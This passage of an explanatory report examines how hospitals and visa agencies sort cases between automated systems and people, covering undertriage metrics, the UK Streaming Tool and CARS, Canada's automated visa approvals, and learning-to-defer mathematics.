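# Sorting cases between automation and people: who decides, and how sorting errors go unseen

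## What it means to sort cases between machines and people

Organisations that receive more cases than their staff can study in full, such as hospitals, courts, visa offices and tax authorities, usually sort them first. Cases that look simple take a quick path, and cases that look difficult go to somebody with the time and training to examine them. In emergency medicine this is called triage. For most of its history, people did the sorting and handled the cases on both paths. Software now does the sorting in many places, and in some of them it also decides the cases on the quick path. The sorting matters a great deal there, because a difficult case that looks simple may never reach a person.

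England's health service is introducing a system of this kind. A patient with a new symptom opens the NHS App and answers questions that change with their answers. According to NHS England's July 2026 announcement, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, the AI triage tool then either directs the patient to a service (a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service, or advice on self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to decide who comes first. The tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. Another NHS text on the app says that the triage "will include clinical review". If clinicians check every self-care recommendation, they are treating the tool's output as a draft. But if they check only the cases the tool passes on, they won't learn about the patients who stayed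 at home.

Automated sorting is attractive because it saves time. General practices in England received 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, about three times the 2.7 million of two years earlier (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*). The app's first trial, at a practice in Sussex, cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. In North Carolina, the Duke Cancer Institute's pilot of an AI voice agent cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds, and the institute is now extending it to all eight of its locations (Hughes, 2026, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*). Both reductions measure work saved, and neither shows how many of the diverted callers needed a nurse.

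### Rules, lanes and deferral

The *routing rule* is whatever decides where a case goes, such as a score with a cut-off, a checklist, or a nurse's judgment. In the *automated lane*, a machine settles the case and no person looks at it individually. In the *human lane*, a person examines it in full. Many quick paths still have people working on them, though hurriedly, and *fast lane* is the better term for these.

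*Deferral* means that a machine hands a case to a person instead of deciding it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a research literature called learning to defer, in which a model either acts or passes the example to a human or another expert, usually by a formula that compares their likely errors. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the machine decides itself. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) uses the word in this sense, though in one of its benchmarks the "experts" who receive the deferred cases are other trained models. A coverage figure of 80% in a technical paper therefore doesn't guarantee that a person saw the other 20%.

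Sorting cases between a machine and people can produce fewer errors than giving the machine every case, even when the machine is more accurate than the people. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) examines this using photographs of the back of the eye, which doctors use to detect diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of blindness. Doctors got about 5.5% of the cases wrong, and an algorithm that read every photograph got 4% wrong. Splitting the photographs between algorithm and doctors brought the error down to roughly 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the images but far more than its average on a small remainder, so it was a poor choice for those patients despite its good average. Handing the easy images to the algorithm also freed doctors to give the others more attention. The argument for sorting is strong, but the gain depends on knowing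 which images belong to which group.

### Three meanings of "hard"

In this report, a *hard case* is one that needed full human examination, wherever the routing rule sent it. *Undertriage* means rating a case as less serious or less complex than it is, so that it gets too little attention. *Overtriage* is the opposite mistake, which wastes attention.

People who design routing rules can mean different things by a "hard" case. In a hospital, it tends to mean one that is medically urgent. In a visa office, it may mean one that is legally complex, such as an application that isn't urgent but depends on a disputed document. When deciding what to automate, the relevant meaning is a case that the particular machine is likely to get wrong.

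Equally urgent cases can differ in how hard they are for a machine. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested the consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it short patient descriptions written by clinicians and varied details such as the patient's race and sex. On textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, a torn aorta), none of its 128 responses undertriaged the patient, meaning none recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. On two other emergencies, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), 33 of 64 responses told the patient to see a doctor within a day or two when the right answer was the emergency department. That 52% comes from only two scenarios, so it is not an estimate for emergencies in general.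 But doctors had put all six conditions in the top category of urgency, and the tool undertriaged only these two.

If a machine judges urgency, a rule that sends urgent cases to a person fails for the patients whose urgency the machine can't recognise. In the asthma case, the tool's output mentioned the raised carbon dioxide and correctly called it an early sign of poor ventilation, but then gave reasons to discount the danger.

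### Four outcomes, unequally visible

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 cases, of which 500 are hard. Its routing rule sends 8,000 to a machine, a coverage of 80%, and 2,000 to staff. The machine's 8,000 cases include 100 of the hard ones.

| | Human lane | Automated lane | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Easy cases | 1,600 | 7,900 | 9,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

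The agency will hear about the 1,600 easy cases in the human lane, because staff will open the files, find nothing in them, and complain. Managers can also count these cases at the end of the week. In an emergency department, such cases use up resources and worsen crowding for everyone else. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a review from October 2026, contrasts these effects with the delayed recognition of serious illness that undertriage causes.

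No person sees the 100 hard cases in the automated lane, so nobody can notice that they are hard. Some of the people involved may come back sicker, appeal, or turn up at a different hospital, but no one at the agency has a reason to connect that with a routing decision made weeks before. The agency's own statistics may not help either if it checks the true answer mostly for cases that somebody had already flagged, a distortion known as verification bias. Raghu and colleagues allow for planners who treat an algorithm's error as worse than a doctor's, and one reason they give is that people may find the algorithm's error harder to identify and correct.

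Even the 7,900 correctly automated cases can be hard to define. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol* studied a Norwegian trauma centre that treats about 3,400 people a year for minor injuries alone. The researchers judged this group too ill-defined to use in their error rates, so they chose a formula that excludes it.

The imbalance affects how people set the rule. In another Norwegian study, *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan*, the existing criteria missed 44 of 384 severely injured patients. Letting a further group of criteria, the "patient factors", trigger an alert alone would have cut that to 11, but it would also have flagged 223 more people without severe injuries, on top of the 1,462 already flagged. Trauma teams would notice every one of those 223 alerts, whereas the 33 severely injured patients the change would have caught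 are known only because researchers compared the criteria with the injury scores of everyone in the study.

### One system, two error rates

The agency sent 100 of its 500 hard cases to the machine, so its *missed share* is 100/500, or 20%. The automated lane held 8,000 cases, including those 100 that should have gone to a person, so its *lane error rate* is 100/8,000, or 1.25%. A spokesman can truthfully say that 98.75% of automated cases were in the right place, even though one hard case in five never reached a person.

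The lane error rate is the weaker guide to safety because, when hard cases are rare, it stays small whatever the sorting rule does. If the agency had picked its 8,000 automated cases by lottery, about 400 hard ones would have been among them, for a lane error rate of 5%. If it had automated all 500 hard cases, the rate would still have been only 6.25%. The rate also improves when easy cases are added. With 5,000 more simple cases in the automated lane, it drops to about 0.8%, even though the same 100 people go unexamined.

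Hospitals have faced this problem in trauma care for years. Many have two levels of alert for incoming injured patients, a full trauma team and a smaller response. Linder, Holmberg and colleagues (2019), in *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation of the new national trauma team*, followed five Swedish hospitals as they changed their criteria for calling the full team. Under the old criteria, 50 severely injured patients did not get one. As a share of the 1,037 patients who got a smaller response or none, that is an undertriage rate of 4.8%, just under the 5% maximum that the American College of Surgeons recommends. As a share of the 93 severely injured patients, it is 53.8%. Choosing at random which registered patients got the full team would have produced a rate of about 7.8% on the first, more flattering measure. Another Swedish study, *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe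 injury*, shows a similar but smaller gap between the two measures.

| Caseload | Hard cases missed | Lane error rate | Missed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 100 | 1.25% (of 8,000) | 20% (of 500) |
| Linder and colleagues, old criteria | 50 | 4.8% (of 1,037) | 53.8% (of 93) |
| Linder and colleagues, new criteria | 39 | 7.1% (of 551) | 49.4% (of 79) |
| *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* | 47 | 11.2% (of 421) | 28.8% (of 163) |

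In the two middle rows, the hospitals missed fewer severely injured patients after the criteria changed, and a slightly smaller share of them, yet the lane error rate rose above the 5% ceiling. The rate rose because the new criteria nearly halved its denominator, the number of limited alerts, almost entirely by dropping people with minor injuries. Neither the fall in the share missed nor the rise in the lane error rate was statistically significant, but a hospital watching only the lane error rate would have concluded that its triage had got worse.

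Medical papers use the term "undertriage" for both fractions. *Calculating trauma triage precision* defines it as the proportion of major trauma patients who get no trauma team, which is the missed share. The older convention, the Cribari matrix, gives the lane error rate. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* repeats the standing criticism that the matrix understates the problem wherever most injuries are minor.

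What counts as an error varies too. Finland's public symptom checker, Omaolo, asks fixed questions and recommends anything from self-care to an ambulance. In *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment*, Liu, Kaila and Koskela (2024) compared it with nurses who assessed the same 877 patients without seeing its answer. The study reported that 97.6% of Omaolo's assessments were safe, but also that it undertriaged 17% of patients and had a sensitivity of 62.6%. The first figure is high because ratings one level below the nurse's were counted as safe. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed studies of such tools and found undertriage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The 2% came from a study that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm.

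### A routing error is not yet a wrong outcome

Sending a case to the wrong lane is a *routing error*. A misrouted case may still come out right, by luck or because it was less demanding than its category suggested. In *Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury*, only 10.6% of the undertriaged patients needed an emergency intervention, compared with 50.9% of the severely injured patients whom staff had triaged correctly. Conversely, 21 of the 102 patients who counted as overtriaged did need an emergency intervention. An injury score is therefore an imperfect proxy for whether a patient needed the full team.

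The Omaolo study could not test whether routing errors are harmless, because every patient in it went on to see a nurse. The checker rated 21 patients as non-urgent, or fit for self-care, whom the nurse considered urgent. A panel reviewed the 21 cases and found no indication that anyone's safety had suffered, but the errors had never taken effect, so this finding doesn't show whether those patients would have been fine at home. A lesser problem is that five of the panel's nine members worked on developing the checker. None of the four studies in a review by Alamoudi and colleagues had assessed adverse events.

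### Fast human procedures as evidence

Alamoudi and colleagues searched the literature from 2015 to late 2025 for prospective tests of AI triage on real primary care patients and found only those four studies. All four tested a rule-based tool or a decision tree, and none tested a system built on machine learning. Evidence of how sorting goes wrong over years and across large caseloads has to come from places where people run the quick path, such as trauma alerts or fast-track courts.

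The comparison is fair for the sorting itself. A person or a program looks briefly at incomplete information, with many cases waiting, and decides how much more attention each case will get. A rule that misses elderly patients after a fall, as both sets of Swedish criteria tended to, will miss them whether a nurse or a program applies it.

The Swedish hospitals and ChatGPT Health differ greatly in what happens after a case is sorted. In the hospitals, a patient on a limited alert still sees the on-call surgeon, who carries out the first examination, and a senior consultant stands by in case the alert is upgraded. A user whom ChatGPT Health advises to wait two days sees no one. Judging automation by fast lanes staffed by people will therefore tend to make it look safer than it is, because someone in those lanes might notice a sorting error.

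A brief human assessment can also miss things. In 19 of the 877 Finnish assessments, the nurse wanted to revise the triage after reading the checker's output, often because the patient had told the machine something different. In those cases, the nurse moved closer to the checker's rating. People also differ, so a patient whom one nurse misjudges may do better with another. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, gave the same kind of wrong answer to the asthma case in 28 of 32 responses, and a service that relied on it would have repeated the mistake with nearly every similar patient.

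## Who sets the criteria: visa sorting in Britain and Canada

Whoever writes a program's routing rule has more influence over the results than any officer deciding single files, because the program repeats its mistakes across similar cases. In most organisations it is hard to find out who that person is. Visa offices are an exception, because inspectors, campaigners and academics have been asking them since at least 2017.

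In August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced a rule for routing visitor visa applications. A clerk checked each application for four things: recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries; a trip costing no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income; two years of employment for the applicant or a sponsor; and a planned stay of less than a month. Applications that met at least three of the four criteria were "non-complex" and went to a junior decision maker, while the rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one. The rule appears in Neal (2023), *An inspection of visit visa operations*. David Neal was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, an outside examiner of the Home Office's work.

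Several people's choices determined how these applications were sorted. Home Office officials defined an easy case by picking the four attributes, and they separately set the cut-offs. If they had required two attributes instead of three, more applications would have gone to junior staff, even with no change in anyone's view of what makes an application simple. Clerks known as uploaders applied the rule. A junior decision maker who found a "non-complex" file difficult could override the rule by passing the file up to more senior staff.

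Speed helps the Home Office meet its aim of deciding standard applications within 15 working days. The department was short of staff when travel resumed after the pandemic, and demand in some countries ran as much as 700% above forecast. Speed also helps uploaders and decision makers meet their daily targets, and applicants with simple cases get their visas sooner. Applicants whom the rule wrongly puts in the slower queue lose out, and they have no say in writing the rule.

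### Red, amber and green

The 2020 rule replaced the Streaming Tool, which the Home Office had used since 2015. The tool rated each application red, amber or green for risk, using data that included the applicant's nationality. Treating people worse because of their nationality normally counts as race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, but the Act lets a minister authorise it for immigration work, and a minister had done so. The decision to use nationality as a criterion was therefore political, and was made well above the staff who used the tool.

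In 2017 the chief inspector warned that the tool might become "a de facto decision-making tool". UK Visas and Immigration, the part of the Home Office that issues visas, strongly rejected this warning. The inspector also warned that the Home Office's checks on decisions did not account for confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. For example, an officer who opens a file marked red may find an ordinary gap in a bank statement suspicious.

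Bolt (2020) returned to the question in *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme*. Assistants typed in the applicant's data to generate the colour rating. Officers decided whether to grant the visa and could finish a case alone if they agreed with the rating, but a manager had to validate any proposed decision that went against it. Bolt's inspectors were confident that officers did not automatically refuse red applications, but less sure that they assessed green ones individually, given the daily quotas and the limited capacity for checking decisions afterwards. Staff in Croydon said that 99.5% of green applications were granted.

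The grant rate may have been that high because the tool was very good at finding applicants who qualified, or because officers had stopped reading the files. To find out which, the Home Office would have needed people to examine a sample of green applications in full without knowing they had been rated green.

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, took the Home Office to court. They argued that the tool discriminated unlawfully by race and that it contained feedback loops. In such a loop, officers scrutinise applicants from a nationality rated as risky more closely and so refuse more of them. The extra refusals then enter the data as evidence of the risk. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 in response to the case, so no court ruled on either argument.

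Later, a Home Office manager who preferred the replacement told Neal's inspectors, "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." This is only one manager's remark, and it conflicts with what Bolt's inspectors saw of the red files, but it describes much the same practice that the 2017 report had warned about.

### What the replacement sorts on

The first version of the new rule made no use of a nationality list. In October 2021 the Home Office brought one back, under a new ministerial authorisation, and a month later it automated part of the sorting in a database. It called the result the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS. Countries qualify for the list through the number of their nationals who claim asylum in Britain, or through the rate at which officers refuse their applications on grounds such as false documents. (Asylum systems have country lists of their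 own, which serve a different purpose.)

Officials write "risk profiles" within the limits of the list. One example in the Home Office's guidance is a profile of first-time travellers of a listed nationality who work for a particular employer, written after intelligence staff have found forged bank statements among such applicants. CARS sends every application that matches a profile to a senior decision maker. Neal's inspectors found that all but one of the profiles in force at the end of 2022 routed applications as complex. Together these covered 21 nationalities.

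One profile covered everyone of a certain nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain visa centre, and sent them all to the slower queue. Its justification was that about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa, though about 94% had not. The inspectors thought the profile was too broad, and they couldn't see how it would reduce the risk when it called for no particular check. The Home Office answered that sending the files to a senior decision maker was itself additional scrutiny. Statistics can't settle whether 6% is high enough to justify that scrutiny, and somebody at the Home Office set a threshold by judging that it was.

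The people applying the rule also changed it. Uploaders had to process 50 applications a day in Liverpool and 70 in Croydon, and one told the inspectors, "We are not reading the information – we are just looking for trigger words". A team leader in Liverpool had emailed uploaders not to enter income that applicants received from investments, family or friends. Without that income, a trip could look too expensive for the applicant, and the application could lose one of the attributes of a simple case. Staff at one centre noticed that decision makers kept returning "non-complex" files from certain places, so they ignored the rating and gave all such files to senior colleagues. The Home Office was also sending a whole age group to the fast lane under a criterion that was not in its published policy.

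Some profiles could not work as written. CARS looked for place names by keyword, but applicants spell place names in different ways, especially names transliterated from another alphabet. One profile applied to anybody born in a region of tens of thousands of square kilometres, and the inspectors doubted that anyone had entered the name of every town in it.

### Accurate by its own criteria

Neal's inspectors randomly sampled 100 of the applications that the Home Office received on 1 November 2022 and judged that CARS had routed 96 correctly. In three others, CARS had followed the rule, but staff should then have moved the file. The remaining application had gone to the fast lane without meeting the criteria. Neal concluded that CARS was generally accurate, though a sample of 100 is too small to show how often rare errors occur.

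The 96% measures accuracy against the Home Office's own criteria. It doesn't show whether those criteria pick out the hard cases, but the figures for all the applications from that day give some indication.

| Applications received 1 November 2022 | Number | Decided within 15 working days |
|---|---|---|
| Non-complex | 3,091 | 91.9% |
| Complex from the start | 2,660 | 50.4% |
| Moved from non-complex to complex | 529 | 29.9% |

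The fast lane first received 3,620 applications, all made at the same standard fee, and junior decision makers moved 529 of them, about one in seven, to senior staff. Not all of these were routing errors. Junior staff in Liverpool said they moved files up instead of asking permission for extra checks, and never learned whether a file had really been complex. But a file they passed on did not count towards their target of 40 to 50 decisions a day, so some of them may well have kept files they should have moved. CARS lets staff move files out of the fast lane, and they do, but this takes up the officer's time and sets the applicant back several places in the queue.

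The Home Office was meant to hold monthly meetings to check that its profiles were still valid. When the inspectors checked the paperwork, 19 profiles had a future review date, 13 were overdue for review by up to 65 weeks, and 13 had no review date. The equality assessment for CARS as a whole was about six months overdue for review and did not mention the age criterion. An old profile can keep sending people to the slow queue after the fraud that prompted it has stopped, and it won't pick up a new kind of fraud.

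### What the overstayers inspection adds

A later inspection looked at people who stay in Britain after their visas expire. It reported that the Home Office received 4.2 million visit visa applications between January 2024 and June 2025, and that CARS routed 21.2% of them as complex (Tuckett, 2026, *An inspection of overstayers*). The figure had been 42% on the single day in 2022. One day is a weak basis for comparison, and the applicants may have changed. But senior managers had told Neal's inspectors that they intended to "be bolder with the tool", and Neal expected the changes to put more applications in the fast lane. A shift of that size affects hundreds of thousands of people a year and can happen without a new law or public announcement.

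By 2025 the visit visa service had more than 200 risk profiles. Officials built them mainly from data on asylum claims by people who had received visas and on refusals for false statements or documents. The profiles do not cover overstaying, because the Home Office does not trust its records of who has left the country. CARS is therefore a poor guide to whether a visitor will go home, which is one of the main things a visitor visa officer needs to predict.

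The data on asylum claims provide some information about the fast lane too, because a person can claim asylum after getting a visa through either lane. The data on refusals for forged documents, however, depend on where officers look. In one week, staff in Croydon found 80 to 100 forgeries in applications that CARS had sent for extra checks. Finding them was useful, but similar forgeries in the fast lane would mostly go uncounted, and the ones found can justify more checks on the same kinds of applicant. This verification bias is a narrower form of the feedback loop that the campaigners complained of in 2020.

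The inspectors who looked into overstaying also examined the records of 100 people whom the Home Office had given short-term visas and later told to leave as overstayers. Staff had made no extra checks on 69 of them. Without a matching sample of visitors who went home on time, this can't show that more checks would have helped. But the Home Office was poorly set up to learn from such cases. Enforcement staff who identify overstayers do not routinely tell the visa service, and decision makers rarely hear that someone they approved has overstayed.

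The Home Office required decision makers on visit visas to complete between 35 and 80 non-complex cases a day, depending on the countries involved. At the upper end, that leaves less than six minutes for each. Managers check at least a quarter of the decisions an experienced junior officer makes on one day a month, or a little over 1% of the month's work. For complex cases, which also get more time, they check at least half of one day's decisions.

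### Canada automates half of the decision

In Britain a person still decides every application in the fast lane, but Canada has gone further. Its federal immigration department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), began using statistical models in 2018 to sort online visitor visa applications from China and India. In January 2022 it extended the sorting to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada (IRCC, 2022).

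A Canadian visa officer must decide whether an applicant is eligible and admissible. Eligibility means that the person meets the requirements for a visit and is likely to leave on time. Admissibility covers matters such as security and criminal records. IRCC automates only positive eligibility decisions.

*Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) describes the process using official documents and interviews with public servants. Rules written by experienced visa officers first pick out applications that show signs of a criminal or security problem, or that need an extra document, such as a consent letter for a child travelling alone. An officer handles all of these in the normal way. A second set of rules, which IRCC derived from past applications by machine learning, sorts the rest into three tiers. Tier 1 holds the simplest applications,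 which might include one from a returning visitor with a good travel record. The model approves eligibility for this tier without an officer's review. Officers decide eligibility in Tiers 2 and 3, and they check admissibility and make the final decision for every applicant.

To get the second set of rules, IRCC's data staff built hundreds of models using applications that officers had approved between 2015 and 2017. They chose one whose rules people could read, because the opaque alternatives performed only slightly better. Lawyers, policy specialists, migration officers and data analysts all review the rules before use, according to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The department keeps the rules secret to prevent fraud.

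A Director General, a senior official, formally approved the officer-written rules and so became the decision-maker of record for every eligibility approval the model issues. Responsibility is therefore clear, although the official has never seen the files. An officer can overturn an automatic approval, but Nalbandian reports that officers are told not to reopen eligibility unless something relevant turns up in the admissibility check or the passport. Officers are therefore unlikely to catch errors that concern only eligibility.

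The department says that the tools never refuse an application or recommend refusal. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the immigration minister, adds that officers are trained not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse. Because automatic refusals are banned, the model's direct mistakes favour the applicant, since the worst it can do alone is find an ineligible person eligible. An applicant whom it wrongly places in Tier 3 gets a human decision, but may wait longer for it. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, reports that the department assessed eligibility 87% faster for non-complex files.

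For some other permits, software can make the final decision to approve an application without an officer. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two schemes in which this happens for some applications: the electronic travel authorisation and an emergency programme for Ukrainians.

### The blind check on automatic approvals

The 2022 briefing said that IRCC redirects "a certain percentage" of automatically approved files to full human review. Nalbandian reports that each day, 10% of Tier 1 files go to officers who assess both eligibility and admissibility without knowing that the model has approved the applicant. IRCC then compares the officers' answers with the model's. It requires 99% agreement, and the model had met that standard from its launch until 19 February 2020.

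This is a much better check than any the inspectors described in Britain, because it covers cases that nobody would otherwise examine. The officers can't defer to the model's answer because they don't know it. A British manager reviewing a visit visa, by contrast, checks a decision that a colleague has already made.

At 99% agreement, officers who rechecked 1,000 of every 10,000 automatic approvals would disagree with about 10. If the sample is representative, they would also disagree with about 90 of the 9,000 they didn't recheck. The check therefore gives a lane error rate of about 1%, but it doesn't give the missed share. To calculate that, IRCC would also have to count the ineligible applicants whom the rules correctly sent to officers. High agreement is also easy to reach in a group that officers would nearly always approve. If 99% of returning visitors qualify, a program that approved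 all of them without checking their applications would also reach about 99% agreement.

A second limitation is that the model learned from officers' past approvals and IRCC tests it against officers' present judgments. An error that officers tend to make can pass from the old files into the rules, and the test will count it as agreement. IRCC has one source of evidence independent of officers' opinions, which is its tracking of how people behave after they are admitted. This can reveal approvals that went wrong, but not applicants who waited longer or were refused without good reason.

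The published result also predates the current models. In January 2022 IRCC updated its models for China and India and added a third for the rest of the world, so agreement up to February 2020 doesn't establish that any of the three is reliable.

### What an applicant can contest

Before it extended the sorting in 2022, IRCC published an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian departments fill in to rate the risks of an automated system. The answers put the visitor visa triage at level 2 of 4 (IRCC, *Q-1772*, 2023). In the University of Toronto study *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared this assessment with discussions among visa applicants on Reddit.

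They found three mismatches between the official documents and applicants' experience. The documents stress transparency, but applicants had to work out the criteria from one another's results. The documents describe a uniform procedure, but applicants' experience depended on where they stood in the international system of travel rights. And the assessment took little account of waiting, which for applicants was one of the main harms. People who post on Reddit about their visas are not typical applicants, and their theories about the triage may be wrong, so the study is better evidence of how little applicants can find out than of how the model sorts their applications.

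In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari said that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. The records they can obtain don't clearly show whether automated triage was used. Another lawyer, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, pointed to internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She argued that an officer who sees a high-risk flag is more likely to look for reasons to refuse.

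The department replied that its officers assess every application fairly, whatever the country of origin, and that its tools are mainly rules-based, work under human oversight and "do not make or alter decisions". It cited its published assessments and its public register of AI systems, and said that refused applicants get written reasons and can ask for reconsideration. Those remedies don't help applicants who are still waiting, and they don't let refused applicants argue that their files were in the wrong tier.

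### Is sorting a decision?

Both governments rely on the idea that sorting happens before the decision and is not part of it. The Home Office maintains that CARS is not a decision-making tool. The idea does not hold for Canada's Tier 1, because the department's own public guidance describes the automatic approvals as "decisions to approve all or part of the application". It is harder to say whether a rating is part of the decision when it only determines which person will look at a file, and how closely.

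The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned one person down, that person asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the data secret, and argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

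EU data protection law restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges were also concerned that applicants would be less protected if only the bank made a decision, because they could then demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

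The ruling binds neither Canada nor Britain, which had left the EU by then, but its test is useful because it depends on what happens after the rating, whatever an organisation calls it. The Streaming Tool's green rating comes close to meeting the test, since 99.5% of applications rated green were granted and a manager had to validate any departure from the rating. However, the ruling concerned people harmed by a score, and Bolt's inspectors found that officers did grant visas to applicants rated red.

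A complex rating from CARS did not settle the outcome. Among students applying for long courses whom it routed as complex in 2024 and early 2025, officers granted visas to 69% and refused 23%. The rating did affect how long people waited and how closely officers looked at their applications. The inspectors who looked into overstaying reached the same conclusion about scrutiny, and the Home Office had said the same when it defended the profile based on the 6% figure. Scrutiny was not always even-handed. Staff told Neal's inspectors that, for one nationality, a decision maker could refuse an application without the extra checks the profile called for, but had to send it for checking before granting it.

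In Canada the answer depends on how much officers rely on the tiers. IRCC could find out by extending its blind check, giving officers some Tier 3 files with the tier hidden and seeing whether they refuse fewer of them than colleagues do in their ordinary work. The check Nalbandian describes covers only Tier 1, where the applicant has already benefited from the model's output.

Canada does not require an impact assessment for a tool that neither makes nor recommends an administrative decision. IRCC classifies its triage of study permits as such a tool and lists it as exempt. In 2022, a parliamentary committee investigated study permits after approval rates for French-speaking African applicants fell as low as 27%, and concluded that racial bias was a factor.

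## How a machine decides when to defer

Officials wrote or approved the rules that sort visa applications in Britain and Canada. A program can also sort cases by its own estimates, keeping those it is likely to get right and passing the rest to a person. The mathematics behind this is short and dates from the 1950s. It guarantees good sorting only if the estimates are accurate, and most failures of deferral begin with a bad estimate of how reliable the program or the person is.

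### Chow's rule

The oldest rule for when a machine should defer comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machine character recognition and published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, a right answer carries none, and abstaining carries a fixed penalty c, between 0 and 0.5. If the program's best answer has a probability p of being right, giving that answer carries an average penalty of 1 − p. The program should therefore abstain when 1 − p is at least c, which means when p is at most 1 − c.

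*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) works through the case where c, the penalty for abstaining, is 0.2 and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1. The program then answers only if its top probability is above 0.8. It only has to determine whether the probability is above that threshold, not whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. For yes-or-no questions, two classifiers are enough. One says yes only when the probability of yes is above 0.8, the other says no only when it is below 0.2, and the system abstains on everything in between.

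In practice an organisation rarely knows c. If its staff can examine a tenth of its cases, it picks the cut-off that sends them a tenth, which sets coverage at 90%. That choice implies a value for c, even if nobody has calculated it.

Chow's rule does not account for who receives the case. The penalty for abstaining is the same whether the person taking over is an expert on this kind of case or is more or less guessing.

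### Adding the person to the calculation

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed learning to defer as a remedy in *Predict Responsibly*. They imagine a program that detects melanoma but is unreliable on a rare form without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at spotting that form, the patients do better when the program answers despite its uncertainty.

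To formalise this, write x for what the program can see of a case, y for the correct answer, h(x) for the program's answer and m for the person's. The deferral rule r(x) equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the program keeps it. In the now traditional version from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the loss on one case is

(1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y}

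where 1{…} is 1 if the statement inside the braces is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the two terms can count at a time. When the program keeps the case, the loss records the program's error, and when it defers, the loss records the person's. The aim is to choose h and r together so that the average loss over all cases is as small as possible.

The best h gives the most probable answer. The best r defers when

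P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

or in words, when the person is at least as likely as the program to be right on this case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, also include a charge c for each deferral, since people's time costs money. The program then defers only if its expected loss exceeds the person's by at least c. For a person who never makes mistakes, this is Chow's rule again. Madras and colleagues proved the more general point that the two approaches coincide whenever the person's loss is the same on every case.

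The person may also have information that the program lacks. A doctor can examine the patient or order another test, so they may do better than even the best possible program that has only the image.

This rule minimises errors, but it doesn't send every hard case to a person. Suppose the program has a 60% chance of being right on some case and the person has a 55% chance. The program keeps the case, and nobody checks a decision that has a 40% chance of being wrong. A second opinion or a further test might be more sensible, but the rule allows only a choice between the program and the person.

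### The same X-ray in two lanes

Suppose a program examines a chest X-ray and finds no collapsed lung. On images like this one, the program is right 85% of the time and the radiologist on duty is right 92% of the time. The hospital counts an error as a loss of 1 and a deferral as a loss of 0.05. The expected loss from errors is 0.15 for the program and 0.08 for the radiologist. The difference of 0.07 is more than the 0.05 loss from deferring, so the program defers to the radiologist.

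Now suppose the program is overconfident and reports a 97% chance of being right, though it is still right only 85% of the time. The rule compares an apparent loss of 0.03 with the radiologist's 0.08 and now assigns the image to the program, although the image, the radiologist and the formula are unchanged. Over 1,000 such images, the program will make about 150 errors, compared with about 80 for the radiologist, but its records will show 97% confidence in each answer.

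A program is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 85% of the cases where its confidence is 85%. Modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

Poor calibration does less damage when the organisation only wants to rank cases. If the program exaggerates its confidence but still puts its cases in the right order, staff can take the tenth it is least confident about and get the same cases they would have got with accurate probabilities. This part of Chow's method therefore still works. Comparing the program with a person does require calibration, because both probabilities must be on the same scale. Raghu and colleagues found that their network's raw output was good enough to rank retinal photographs but not to compare its error rate with the doctors', so they had to recalibrate it first.

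### What "optimal triage" assumed

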